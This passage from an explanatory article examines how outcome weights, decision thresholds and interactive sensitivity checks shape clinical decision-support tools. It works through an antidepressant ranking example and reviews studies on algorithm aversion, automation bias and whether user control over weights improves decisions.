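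The study doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. The patients and their probabilities were invented, so there was no later remission or weight gain to compare. Cipriani and colleagues followed real patients. By eight weeks, 17% of those whose antidepressant was chosen with PETRUSHKA had stopped taking it, compared with 27% under usual care. But that trial tested personalised predictions, preferences and a structured conversation together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights. Both patients and doctors also knew who had used the tool.

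### What a slider position means

Emma's case shows how much can depend on a step that users never see. Suppose her doctor gives remission 0.6 of the weight and splits the remaining 0.4 equally between the three side effects. One way to score the drugs is to use the chance of remission unchanged and score each harm as 100 minus its probability. Venlafaxine then gets 0.6 × 44 = 26.4 for remission and 0.4/3 × (93.5 + 90 + 92) = 36.7 for the harms, for a total of 63.1.

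| Drug | Remission | Weight gain | Sexual dysfunction | Fatigue | Score from the percentages | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 6.5% | 10% | 8% | 63.1 | 75.1 |
| Bupropion | 39% | 1.2% | 5% | 3% | 62.2 | 38.8 |
| Sertraline | 46% | 5% | 25% | 11% | 62.1 | 82.3 |
| Escitalopram | 42% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 50% | 3% | 35% | 52.9 | 30.5 |

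In the first column of scores, four drugs are within 1.4 points of each other. Venlafaxine leads bupropion by about one point and would lose that lead if its chance of remission were two percentage points lower.

The harms also contribute more to venlafaxine's total than remission does, although remission has 60% of the weight. Most patients avoid any given side effect, so the harm scores start near 100, while the remission scores are in the forties. On a stacked bar, most of the long section for side effects is common to all the drugs and doesn't affect their order, although its length might suggest that side effects decided the ranking.

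The order of the drugs depends on how much they differ on each outcome. Emma's chance of remission ranges only from 39% to 46% across the drugs, so with a weight of 0.6 it can separate two drugs' scores by at most 4.2 points. Her chance of weight gain ranges from 1.2% to 50% and can separate them by 6.5 points, even though it has less than a quarter of remission's weight.

Designers often prevent this by rescaling each outcome so that the best drug gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between. Sertraline then scores 100 for remission and bupropion 0, although they are only seven percentage points apart. With the same slider settings, sertraline rises from third to first and bupropion falls from second to fourth (last column). Kleinerman and colleagues call the scores in their formula "normalized" without defining the term, so either method would fit.

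Neither method is wrong, but the same slider position means something different in each. When the tool uses the percentages directly, the weights of 0.6 and 0.133 make one percentage point of remission worth 4.5 points of weight gain. After rescaling, it is worth about 31 points. A doctor who set the slider to mean "remission matters most" could accept the first trade-off but find the second unacceptable.

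Rescaling also makes the exchange rate depend on which drugs are in the list. If the doctor rules out mirtazapine, the highest remaining risk of weight gain drops from 50% to 6.5%. The tool stretches this narrower range over the same 0 to 100, so one point of remission is now worth only 3.4 points of weight gain, even though the doctor hasn't moved the sliders or changed any view about Emma.

Removing a drug can change which of the others ranks first. With 0.45 of the weight on remission and the rest split equally, rescaling puts venlafaxine first, bupropion fourth and mirtazapine last. If the doctor removes mirtazapine, bupropion moves to first. Tools that let clinicians exclude drugs, as PETRUSHKA does, should therefore keep their scales fixed when the list changes.

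Even with a fixed scale, users have to guess what a slider position means. The screen could show the trade-off beside each slider, for instance that one more remission in 100 patients is worth 4.5 more cases of weight gain. Emma and her doctor could discuss that statement much more easily than the number 0.6.

### The weight inside a decision threshold

Many clinical scores predict only one event, and the doctor either acts or doesn't. Such a score has no sliders for weighting outcomes, but whoever picks the decision threshold still sets an outcome weight.

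*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives a short derivation. Let P be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and L the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the patient's risk is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when

p × P > (1 − p) × L

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, so

t / (1 − t) = L / P

The left side is the odds at the threshold. At 10%, the usual threshold for ovarian surgery, the odds are 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses that threshold is in effect setting one slider to 9 and another to 1.

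*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives a ratio of 4:1 at a threshold of 20%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample for expert review, which correspond to ratios from about 19:1 down to 2.33:1.

These ratios change fastest at low thresholds. Moving a threshold from 5% to 10% cuts the relative weight of a missed cancer from 19 to 9, while moving it from 25% to 30% cuts the weight only from 3 to 2.33. A threshold slider with evenly spaced marks would therefore be far more sensitive at the low end, where doctors worried about cancer are likely to set it.

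The choice of weights can decide whether a test is worth using. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a group of men with raised PSA levels, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. In their example, a further test detects 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies, while a biopsy for everyone finds all 100 cancers but leads to 900 unnecessary biopsies.

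Two doctors who agree on every fact in this example can still reach different decisions because they weigh unnecessary biopsies differently. A doctor with a 10% threshold counts the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. The test is then worth 40 − 90/9 = 30, the same as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone is worth 100 − 900/9 = 0, so this doctor should use the test. For a doctor with a 5% threshold, the fraction is a nineteenth. The test is worth about 35 and biopsying everyone about 53, so this doctor should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

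A threshold depends both on priorities and on how well the treatment works, which has to be estimated from data. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm at a heart-attack risk of 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%, even with the two events still considered equally bad.

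In this example, the two ingredients are easy to separate:

threshold = (importance of a side effect relative to a heart attack × risk of the side effect) / relative reduction in heart attacks

A patient who considers a stroke twice as bad as a heart attack would need a threshold of 2 × 1% / 0.1, or 20%, for the first drug. A tool could collect this ratio from the patient and take the other two numbers from trials, which would be clearer than asking a patient or doctor to name a percentage. If a later trial showed that the drug worked twice as well as previously thought, the tool could halve the threshold to 10% without the patient having to reconsider the ratio.

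## Do interactive sensitivity checks keep users engaged?

Emma's doctor may not know whether to give remission 0.5 or 0.6 of the weight. A sensitivity check shows whether the difference matters by changing a weight or an input and measuring how much the result changes. Developers can run these checks once before releasing a tool, but an interactive tool lets clinicians run them for each patient. Supporters hope this will make clinicians think harder before accepting a recommendation, but the evidence is mixed.

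### Where the recommendation changes

The simplest check is to change one weight while keeping the others in the same proportion to one another. The weight at which the recommended option changes is called the switching value, and software can calculate it without anyone moving a slider.

Suppose drug A scores G points more than drug B for remission, while B scores L points more than A on the average of the side effects. If remission has weight w and the side effects share the remaining 1 − w equally, A leads when

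w × G > (1 − w) × L

The two drugs tie at the switching value:

w* = L / (G + L)

If A is better on both counts, there is no switching value, because no weight puts B first.

For Emma, the simpler method scored remission as its percentage chance and each harm as 100 minus its percentage risk. Venlafaxine scores 44 for remission and bupropion 39, so G is 5. Their average scores for the three harms are 91.8 and 96.9, so L is 5.1. The switching value is therefore 5.1/10.1, or 0.505. The same calculation for sertraline and venlafaxine gives 5.5/7.5, or 0.733.

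| Drug ranked first | Weight on remission, using the percentages | Cases of side effects that one more remission is worth, using the percentages | Weight on remission, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bupropion | Below 0.505 | Fewer than 3.1 | Below 0.187 |
| Venlafaxine | 0.505 to 0.733 | 3.1 to 8.25 | 0.187 to 0.465 |
| Sertraline | Above 0.733 | More than 8.25 | Above 0.465 |

Escitalopram and mirtazapine never rank first when the harms are weighted equally, because venlafaxine scores better than both on remission and on the average of the harms.

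The last column gives the switches after rescaling, which puts a slider at 0.6 well inside the range where sertraline ranks first. The distance between the slider and a switch therefore depends on the scoring method.

### What to conclude from a nearby switch

Emma's doctor gives remission a weight of 0.6, which is 0.095 above the weight at which bupropion and venlafaxine switch places. One drug's lead over the other equals the distance from the switch multiplied by G + L, so here it is 0.095 × 10.1, or just under one point. When the switch is nearby, the two drugs are almost equally good by the doctor's own weights, and choosing the runner-up loses little.

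Telling Emma how the two drugs differ would be a better use of the consultation than setting the slider more exactly. Among 100 patients like her, venlafaxine would lead to 5 more remissions than bupropion and about 5 more cases of each side effect. She can say which drug she prefers without putting a number on her preferences.

The doctor should also recheck the predictions. Venlafaxine's lead would disappear if its chance of remission were 2 percentage points lower, and a trial with 500 patients on the drug would measure that chance only to within about 4 points. The sliders that Kleinerman and colleagues tested let physicians vary the weights but not the predictions.

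A distant switch is reassuring about the weight that the doctor moved, but the answer might still depend on the others.

### Moving several weights at once

Emma split the weight equally among the three harms only for convenience. Suppose remission keeps its 0.6, and the computer divides the other 0.4 among the harms at random, with every division equally likely. Venlafaxine then comes first in about 72% of the draws, sertraline in 27%, and mirtazapine in less than 1%. Mirtazapine comes first only when nearly all the weight on harms goes to sexual dysfunction, for which it has the lowest risk of the five drugs.

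The 72% depends on the range of weights that the designer lets the computer draw from, and many of those draws represent people whose worries are quite different from Emma's. Users can easily misread it as the probability that venlafaxine is right for her. It is more useful to know that venlafaxine beats sertraline whenever the weight on sexual dysfunction is more than three-eighths of the weight on weight gain. Emma is very worried about both, so nearly all the draws that resemble her priorities favour venlafaxine.

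Software can also search for the smallest shift of weight between any two outcomes that changes the advice. For Emma, that is a shift of 0.06 from sexual dysfunction to remission, which puts sertraline first. This is a smaller change than either of the two that the doctor would find by moving the remission slider alone. But Emma is unlikely to make it, because she would have to care less about sexual dysfunction. The doctor therefore needs to see which weights would have to change as well as by how much.

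### Changing the patient's details

The same checks work on the facts that go into a risk score. Jack's total of 14 on the covid-19 score includes one point for his breathing rate. A rate of 30 or more would give him a second point and move him to the top band, where the death rate was about twice as high, so it would be sensible for a nurse to count his breaths again. His own risk would rise by less than that, because someone at the top of a band is usually sicker than the band's average patient.

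A search for the smallest change might also report that Jack would reach the top band if he were 80. That is true but doesn't help him, so designers have to specify which details can be wrong or can change. Even then, the result shows how the model behaves and may not predict the effect of treatment. In the pneumonia project, deleting asthma from a record would have raised the predicted risk, although losing asthma does not make a patient sicker.

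*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype for cases where the doctor doesn't have every laboratory result yet. It predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and shows the uncertainty as a shaded band around the prediction. It also lists the five missing tests that would narrow the band most. To rank a test, the software samples 500 plausible results, recalculates the prediction with each, and averages the remaining uncertainty. The clinician can click on one or more tests and preview the narrower band before ordering anything.

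In old intensive-care records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 without any laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. It reached 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results that the software had recommended getting, so the recommendations pick out informative tests. But if the whole uncertainty band already lies above the doctor's threshold for starting antibiotics, another test may narrow the band without changing the treatment. A switching value would show whether any plausible result could take the patient across the threshold.

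### Testing an expert's weights

Developers also use sensitivity checks to defend weights that they could not estimate from data. Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026), in *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, describe a system for children who may have cerebral visual impairment, which is poor vision caused by the brain and not the eyes. No guideline gives numerical weights for the evidence, so one of the clinicians chose them: 0.80 for abnormal eye movements, 0.75 for a loss in the visual field and 0.70 for an abnormal electrical response to light or patterns. The system combines them like this:

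support = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃)

A child with all three findings gets 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.985. The team shifted the weights by 10% and also tried setting them all to 0.75, which lowered the top score only to 0.984. They concluded that the high scores of children with several findings did not depend on the small differences between the weights.

The conclusion is correct, but the formula almost guarantees it. Three weights of 0.5 would still give a score of 0.875. Cutting all three of the expert's weights by 10% gives 0.966, and raising them by 10% gives 0.995. But only 6 of the 62 children had all three findings, and 29 had exactly one. For those 29, the score equals the weight of that finding, so changing the weight by 10% changes the score by 10%.

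The system has no threshold at which a doctor would act, and the researchers had no independent diagnoses to compare its scores with. The check shows that some scores are stable, but it can't show whether a different weight would change any child's care. Miladinović and colleagues say they did not validate the weights clinically or study how clinicians use the output.

### Why designers want users to reflect

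An interactive check is supposed to keep users engaged as well as reveal a fragile ranking. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, a 2022 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke argue that developers have given much more attention to bias in algorithms than to bias in the people who use them. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. They call for interfaces that borrow from decision science and behavioural economics to nudge users towards more critical and reflective decisions.

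A slider could plausibly work as such a nudge, because a doctor who has to decide how much Emma cares about weight gain can't simply accept the top drug on a list. But Kostick-Quenet and Gerke were making a proposal and did not run an experiment to test whether reflective interfaces lead to better decisions.

Testing whether interactive sensitivity checks keep users engaged requires a definition of engagement. Researchers have measured it in at least three ways, by how much users click, how well they understand the model, and how many of its errors they catch, but only catching errors protects patients from bad advice.

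### Clicking

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, recorded how clinicians used AICare, a system for kidney patients on dialysis and women expecting more than one baby. AICare plots a patient's predicted risk across visits. Clinicians can hover over the curve to see the measurements behind any point, or pick a variable from a ranked list and overlay its history on the curve. They can't yet change a value to see what would happen, but the team plans to add this.

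Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees in China each assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. The order varied between participants. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians hovered over the curve 2.1 times on average, and the three junior clinicians 0.6 times. The senior clinicians also paged through the list of risk factors about twice as often as the junior ones.

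The researchers interpret this as experts questioning the AI while novices rely on it. They may be right, but doctors also hover over charts they can't read, and several participants called the charts messy or overwhelming. Three junior clinicians are also too few to generalize from.

With AICare, participants' average rating of their mental workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100, and their confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. The accuracy results come from only eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right in 29 of 40 judgments with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The five senior clinicians were right 20 times out of 25 with AICare and 14 without it, while the three juniors were right 9 times out of 15 with it and 11 without it. The model alone was right in 8 of the 10 cases.

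A tool that raises confidence more reliably than accuracy is risky because a confident doctor has less reason to recheck a decision. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but they report accuracy for all the cases together, so their figures don't show how often clinicians caught its mistakes. The interviews give a few examples, including a chief physician who noticed that the system's written summary had listed digestive disease as a risk factor for a patient whose record showed none.

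The evidence for SepsisLab is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues showed it to six clinicians from one hospital for about half an hour each. The same six clinicians' complaints about an existing sepsis alert had shaped the design. All six liked the recommended tests, but the researchers did not measure any decisions. When told which tests the model needed, one physician said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". That enthusiasm looks a lot like the unchecked acceptance that reflective interfaces are meant to prevent.

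### Understanding

Trying out changes might at least teach people how a model works. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this in large randomised experiments with online participants. The three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a defendant would break the terms of release, and what someone's profession was, based on a short biography. Some participants saw a fixed explanation of the AI's prediction. Others could change the details of the case and see how the prediction changed, as a doctor might change Jack's breathing rate.

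The interactive version did not improve decisions. In the two tasks about defendants, participants who had it were more likely to find the AI's help useful. But when the researchers asked which details mattered, these participants were more likely to name features such as age and race, and less likely to name the ones the model relied on most. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases.

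People probably test what they already suspect. Someone who thinks age matters changes the age, sees the prediction move and feels confirmed, without trying the variables that would have moved it further. A doctor who worries about weight gain could do the same with Emma's sliders and never find that a smaller shift in weight between sexual dysfunction and remission would change the result. Random draws and searches for the smallest change have an advantage here because the computer tries every weight, not just the one the doctor is thinking about.

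The experiments show that people can find a what-if control useful and still end up understanding the model less well. The participants were not clinicians judging patients, however, and clinicians may explore a medical model more skilfully.

### Catching errors

In medicine and aviation, people use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt quick, habitual judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

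Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had one of three forcing designs: they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
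| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When designs forced people to think, the share who got the answer right despite bad advice more than tripled. People with no AI still did much better on the same meals, so these designs undid less than half of the damage from the bad advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants using these designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the AI's errors would do. It might be worthwhile if an error could mean a missed cancer, but probably not if the choice is between two similar antidepressants.

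None of the three designs was a sensitivity check, but one could easily be adapted for a tool with adjustable weights. The tool could ask the doctor to choose a drug, or set the weights, before it shows a ranking. The physicians in the antidepressant experiment first chose a drug unaided in all three designs, so that study can't show whether committing early made them more careful or just more stubborn.

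The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy thinking hard. Among those who enjoy it more, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite bad advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, though that increase could be due to chance.

Following AI advice isn't a fault in itself, so researchers need to look at cases in which the advice is wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who had AI advice with clinicians who had none. In every case, clinicians who received an AI recommendation chose the recommended treatment plan more often than unaided clinicians did. Whether this influence does harm depends on the quality of the plan, which an expert panel scored separately for each case.

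### Time and fatigue

The more participants in the meal experiment trusted a design and wanted to use it again, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The physicians who rated sliders the most useful of the three antidepressant designs may therefore have been judging how pleasant the tool was, so their ratings can't replace a count of errors caught.

Checks also take time. The senior clinicians spent an average of 132 seconds on a case with AICare and 114 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference of that size would add nine minutes to a clinic of 30 patients. A compulsory 30-second wait on each case would add 15 minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can raise mental effort and reduce performance or trust.

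These experiments are too short to measure fatigue. Clinicians used AICare for five cases each, and the meal task took about 15 minutes. A doctor might examine every switch on the first day and click past them by the third month, as people do with cookie notices. One SepsisLab clinician worried about seeing too much at once and suggested revealing the information in steps.

A tool could run the checks in the background and interrupt the doctor only if a small change in the weights, or a plausible error in a prediction, would alter the advice. For Emma, it would show the choice between venlafaxine and bupropion, or between venlafaxine and sertraline, but it would show nothing for a patient with one clearly best option. The designers would have to decide carefully what counts as a small change, because a limit set too high would bring back the constant interruptions.

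### Moving the sliders until the tool agrees

With Emma's predictions and free use of all four sliders, a doctor can put any of the five drugs first. Setting remission to 3, sexual dysfunction to 2, and fatigue and weight gain to zero puts mirtazapine first, despite its 50% risk of weight gain. Escitalopram comes first with remission at 10, fatigue at 7, weight gain at 4 and sexual dysfunction at zero. A doctor who prefers a drug out of habit can therefore keep adjusting the sliders until it ranks first, and then record that the tool supported the choice.

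A doctor who sees mirtazapine at the bottom might realise that the sliders don't reflect how badly the patient sleeps or how much sexual side effects troubled her last time, and correct them. Another doctor might make the same changes to get rid of an unwelcome answer. Both doctors would count as highly engaged if engagement were measured by clicks, and neither the AICare recordings nor the antidepressant experiment distinguishes between their motives.

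The difference would be easier to see if the doctor and patient agreed on the weights before the ranking appeared, and if the tool kept that first version beside any later one, with a short reason for each change. If one doctor's revisions nearly always ended with the same drug ranked first, a reviewer would have grounds to ask why.

The tool could also let the doctor name a preferred drug, then find the weights closest to the patient's own that would rank it first. For mirtazapine to rank first with remission still weighted at 0.6, sexual dysfunction would need at least 93% of the weight on side effects. The doctor can then ask Emma whether she would accept a 50% risk of weight gain and a 35% risk of fatigue to lower her risk of sexual dysfunction from 10% to 3%. She would probably say no, because she has already said that gaining weight worries her a great deal.

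## Does control over weights improve use and decisions?

The main argument for letting doctors adjust the weights is that people often refuse to use a calculation they can't influence. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it predicts better than the person does. A hospital might prefer to lock the weights so that doctors can't adjust them until the score matches their own opinion, but a small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if control persuades more doctors to use the score.

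Most of the experiments on this question involve students or online workers. Most also let people change the algorithm's answer, not its weights.

### The right to change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more money for better forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether to use the model's 20 forecasts or their own. Some could use the model only as it stood, while others could alter its forecasts within limits. A second experiment used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. The table gives the share of people who chose the model.

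| Experiment | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths ranks, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Maths ranks, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | – |

People who can adjust a model's forecasts by at most two percentiles have almost no control over them, but nearly as many chose the model under that limit as under a limit of ten. On average, those who chose it used only part of the adjustment they were allowed, moving its forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under limits of 10, 5 and 2.

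A tight limit on how far users can move a forecast also limits how much error they can add. If they can move it by at most two percentiles, a model with an average error of 17.5 can't end up above 19.5. Limiting a predictive weight doesn't give the same guarantee, because the effect of changing it varies by patient. Raising a coefficient by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum for a patient who is one standard deviation above average on that variable, but 1.5 for a patient who is three above. A designer who wants the same protection has to limit how far the predicted risk itself can move.

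### Changing a weight instead

Researchers at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany compared the two kinds of control directly in March 2021. They asked 157 students to forecast a share price ten times, using four factors that influenced it. Each student decided once whether to be paid for their own forecasts or for those of a forecasting computer.

Of the students who had no control over the computer, 44% chose it. In a second group, who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to €5, 69% chose it, a statistically significant increase. A third group could instead set how much weight the computer gave to one of the four factors, investor mood. Of these students, 58% chose the computer, which was not significantly more than with no control (p = 0.144).

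The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of control over inputs. The rise was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 33. The experiment had 52 or 53 students in each group and would have needed roughly 190 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 14 points. The difference between the two kinds of control could easily be chance too (p = 0.25), so the data don't show that changing the answer works better than changing a weight.

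The control over the weight was also weak. Students chose one of four settings, only once, for a factor the instructions described as having only a moderate influence, while those who could adjust the answer could do so in every round. A doctor with sliders for several variables, or for one she considers decisive, might react differently.

Students' forecasts were about equally accurate with control over the answer and control over the weight. The average error across everyone in each group, whichever forecasts they chose, was €16.18 with no control, €15.14 with control over the answer and €15.15 with control over the weight. Fewer students chose the computer when they could change only a weight, but their changes did not make its forecasts less accurate.

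Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested control over how a model is built. Online workers were more willing to use the model when they could choose its training algorithm, the procedure that fits the model to the data, but not when they could change its inputs. Giving them control over both how the model was built and its answers worked no better than giving them either alone. Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the earlier test of control over answers and only partly confirmed its results, so the large effects in the table may not appear with every group of people.

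This result is weak evidence about sliders, because choosing which facts a model uses is different from deciding how much each one counts. It is more relevant to the Berlin web page on which kidney specialists tick variables, though specialists have opinions about blood groups and transplant age that online workers wouldn't have, so they might value the choice more.

### Seeing how the model works

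Perhaps people want control only because they can't see what the model is doing. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 online participants who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model had one curve for each variable, like the models doctors edit in GAM Changer. Only half the participants saw these curves.

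Only 180 of the participants chose whether to use the model, because the other 100 saw its predictions automatically and could change them freely. When people could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't adjust the predictions. Seeing the curves made no significant difference. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, although a sample of this size can't rule out an increase of up to about 18 percentage points.

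People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles against 116, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting such a small effect reliably would have taken 1,289 participants. Participants saw the curves once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the curves described the model in general, not individual predictions. A doctor who sees that a particular patient's temperature falls in an odd dip in the curve has a more specific reason to trust or distrust the result.

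### Willing, satisfied or accurate

All these experiments measured whether people would use a model. A tool's developer might also report whether users like it or whether their decisions improve. A tool can do well on one of these three measures and poorly on another.

In a fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 online workers make ten forecasts and then told them how well they had done. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, and others could adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and remained so after learning the size of their errors. Those who could not adjust them became less satisfied, although their forecasts were at least as accurate. Before a second round of ten, everyone could choose a method again. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts earlier, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of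 those who had been forced to use them.

In the second round, the average errors were 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People picked these methods, so some of the differences may come from the people. The figures still give a rough idea of when control pays off. For a whole group,

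average error = share using the model × their error + share not using it × their error

Suppose 47% use a model they can't change and 71% use one they can, as in the third experiment.

| Rule | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 | 21.5 |
| Changes of up to 10 percentiles | 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 | 19.8 |
| Any changes | 0.71 × 20.3 + 0.29 × 24.5 | 21.5 |

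Limited control improves the group's forecasts because more people use the model and their adjustments can't make it much worse. With unlimited control, bad adjustments cancel the whole gain from greater use. If the hospital's software calculates the score for every patient and doctors have to act on it, control can't increase use, and unlimited adjustment raises the error from 18.2 to 20.3.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, isolated the effect of adjustments on accuracy. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the same maths task but chose between the model's estimates and another person's. The researchers had selected the two sets of estimates to be almost identical, so choosing the model more often couldn't improve accuracy. When participants had to accept the estimates, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimates raised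 this by 7 percentage points. It also raised their confidence in their forecasts from 41 to 48 out of 100, even though their average error grew slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04).

The 66% figure is also evidence against the idea that people simply dislike algorithms. In the other experiments, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement, so some apparent algorithm aversion may be a preference for one's own opinion over anyone else's.

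Participants changed 60% of the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the rest. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake. But participants had no way to recognise the worst estimates. They could not tell from a modest profile, for example, that a student had scored brilliantly. To catch such an error, a person needs a fact that the model lacks, like the professor's broken leg.

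### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings that were presented as a way to adjust it, whether or not the settings had any effect. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves.

The effect may be much smaller than it first seemed. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 Americans in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that sorted posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider. On a seven-point scale, the largest difference in satisfaction between any two versions was about 0.13 points, compared with about 1 point for the fake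 slider in 2018. Only about 30% of the people with a slider touched it, and any benefit seemed confined to them. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

Moving a slider in a medical score usually changes the result, but sometimes very little. Because of the flat maximum, a doctor who adjusts a predictive weight might feel in control of a ranking that would have been nearly the same without her adjustment. Satisfaction ratings don't show whether a control is useful, so developers should also report how often a typical adjustment changes the recommendation.

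### Pathologists and an image search

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with doctors. Its prototype, SMILY, helps pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue. The pathologist submits a biopsy image, and the software finds similar images from past patients and shows their diagnoses.

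A neural network converts every image into 128 numbers, which work like coordinates, and the software retrieves the images whose coordinates are closest. These may not be the images the pathologist considers most similar. They might share the same background tissue when she cares only about the glands. SMILY therefore lets her crop the image, mark good examples among the results, or move sliders for features such as fused glands, which help distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer.

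To build a slider, pathologists first label images that do or don't show the feature. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the 128-number space that leads from images without it to images with it. Moving the slider to +0.5 changes the search as follows:

new search point = original point + 0.5 × direction for fused glands

The software then retrieves the images nearest to the new point. The sliders work. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a slider rated the presence of the chosen feature at 5.4 out of 7 in the slider results and 2.6 in the others.

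Twelve pathologists then diagnosed six difficult prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary search that listed the most similar images.

| Rating out of 7 | SMILY | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.55). With only 36 diagnoses for each version, even a difference of 20 percentage points would probably not have reached significance, and Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would require a full clinical trial. The ratings also apply to the whole tool, which grouped the results by diagnosis, so the sliders may explain only part of the difference in ratings.

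The pathologists used the controls for more than finding images. When a search returned something surprising, some removed part of the image and searched again to find out whether they or the software had made a mistake. Others moved the fused-glands slider back and forth to see where a borderline case lay between the two grades.

The same slider can mislead a pathologist who already suspects grade 4. She can push it towards fused glands and fill the screen with grade 4 cases, but they appear because she asked for them and add no evidence about her patient. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" into the search. Cai and colleagues recognise this risk of confirmation bias and suggest the software could point out searches the user hasn't tried.

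### From online workers to doctors

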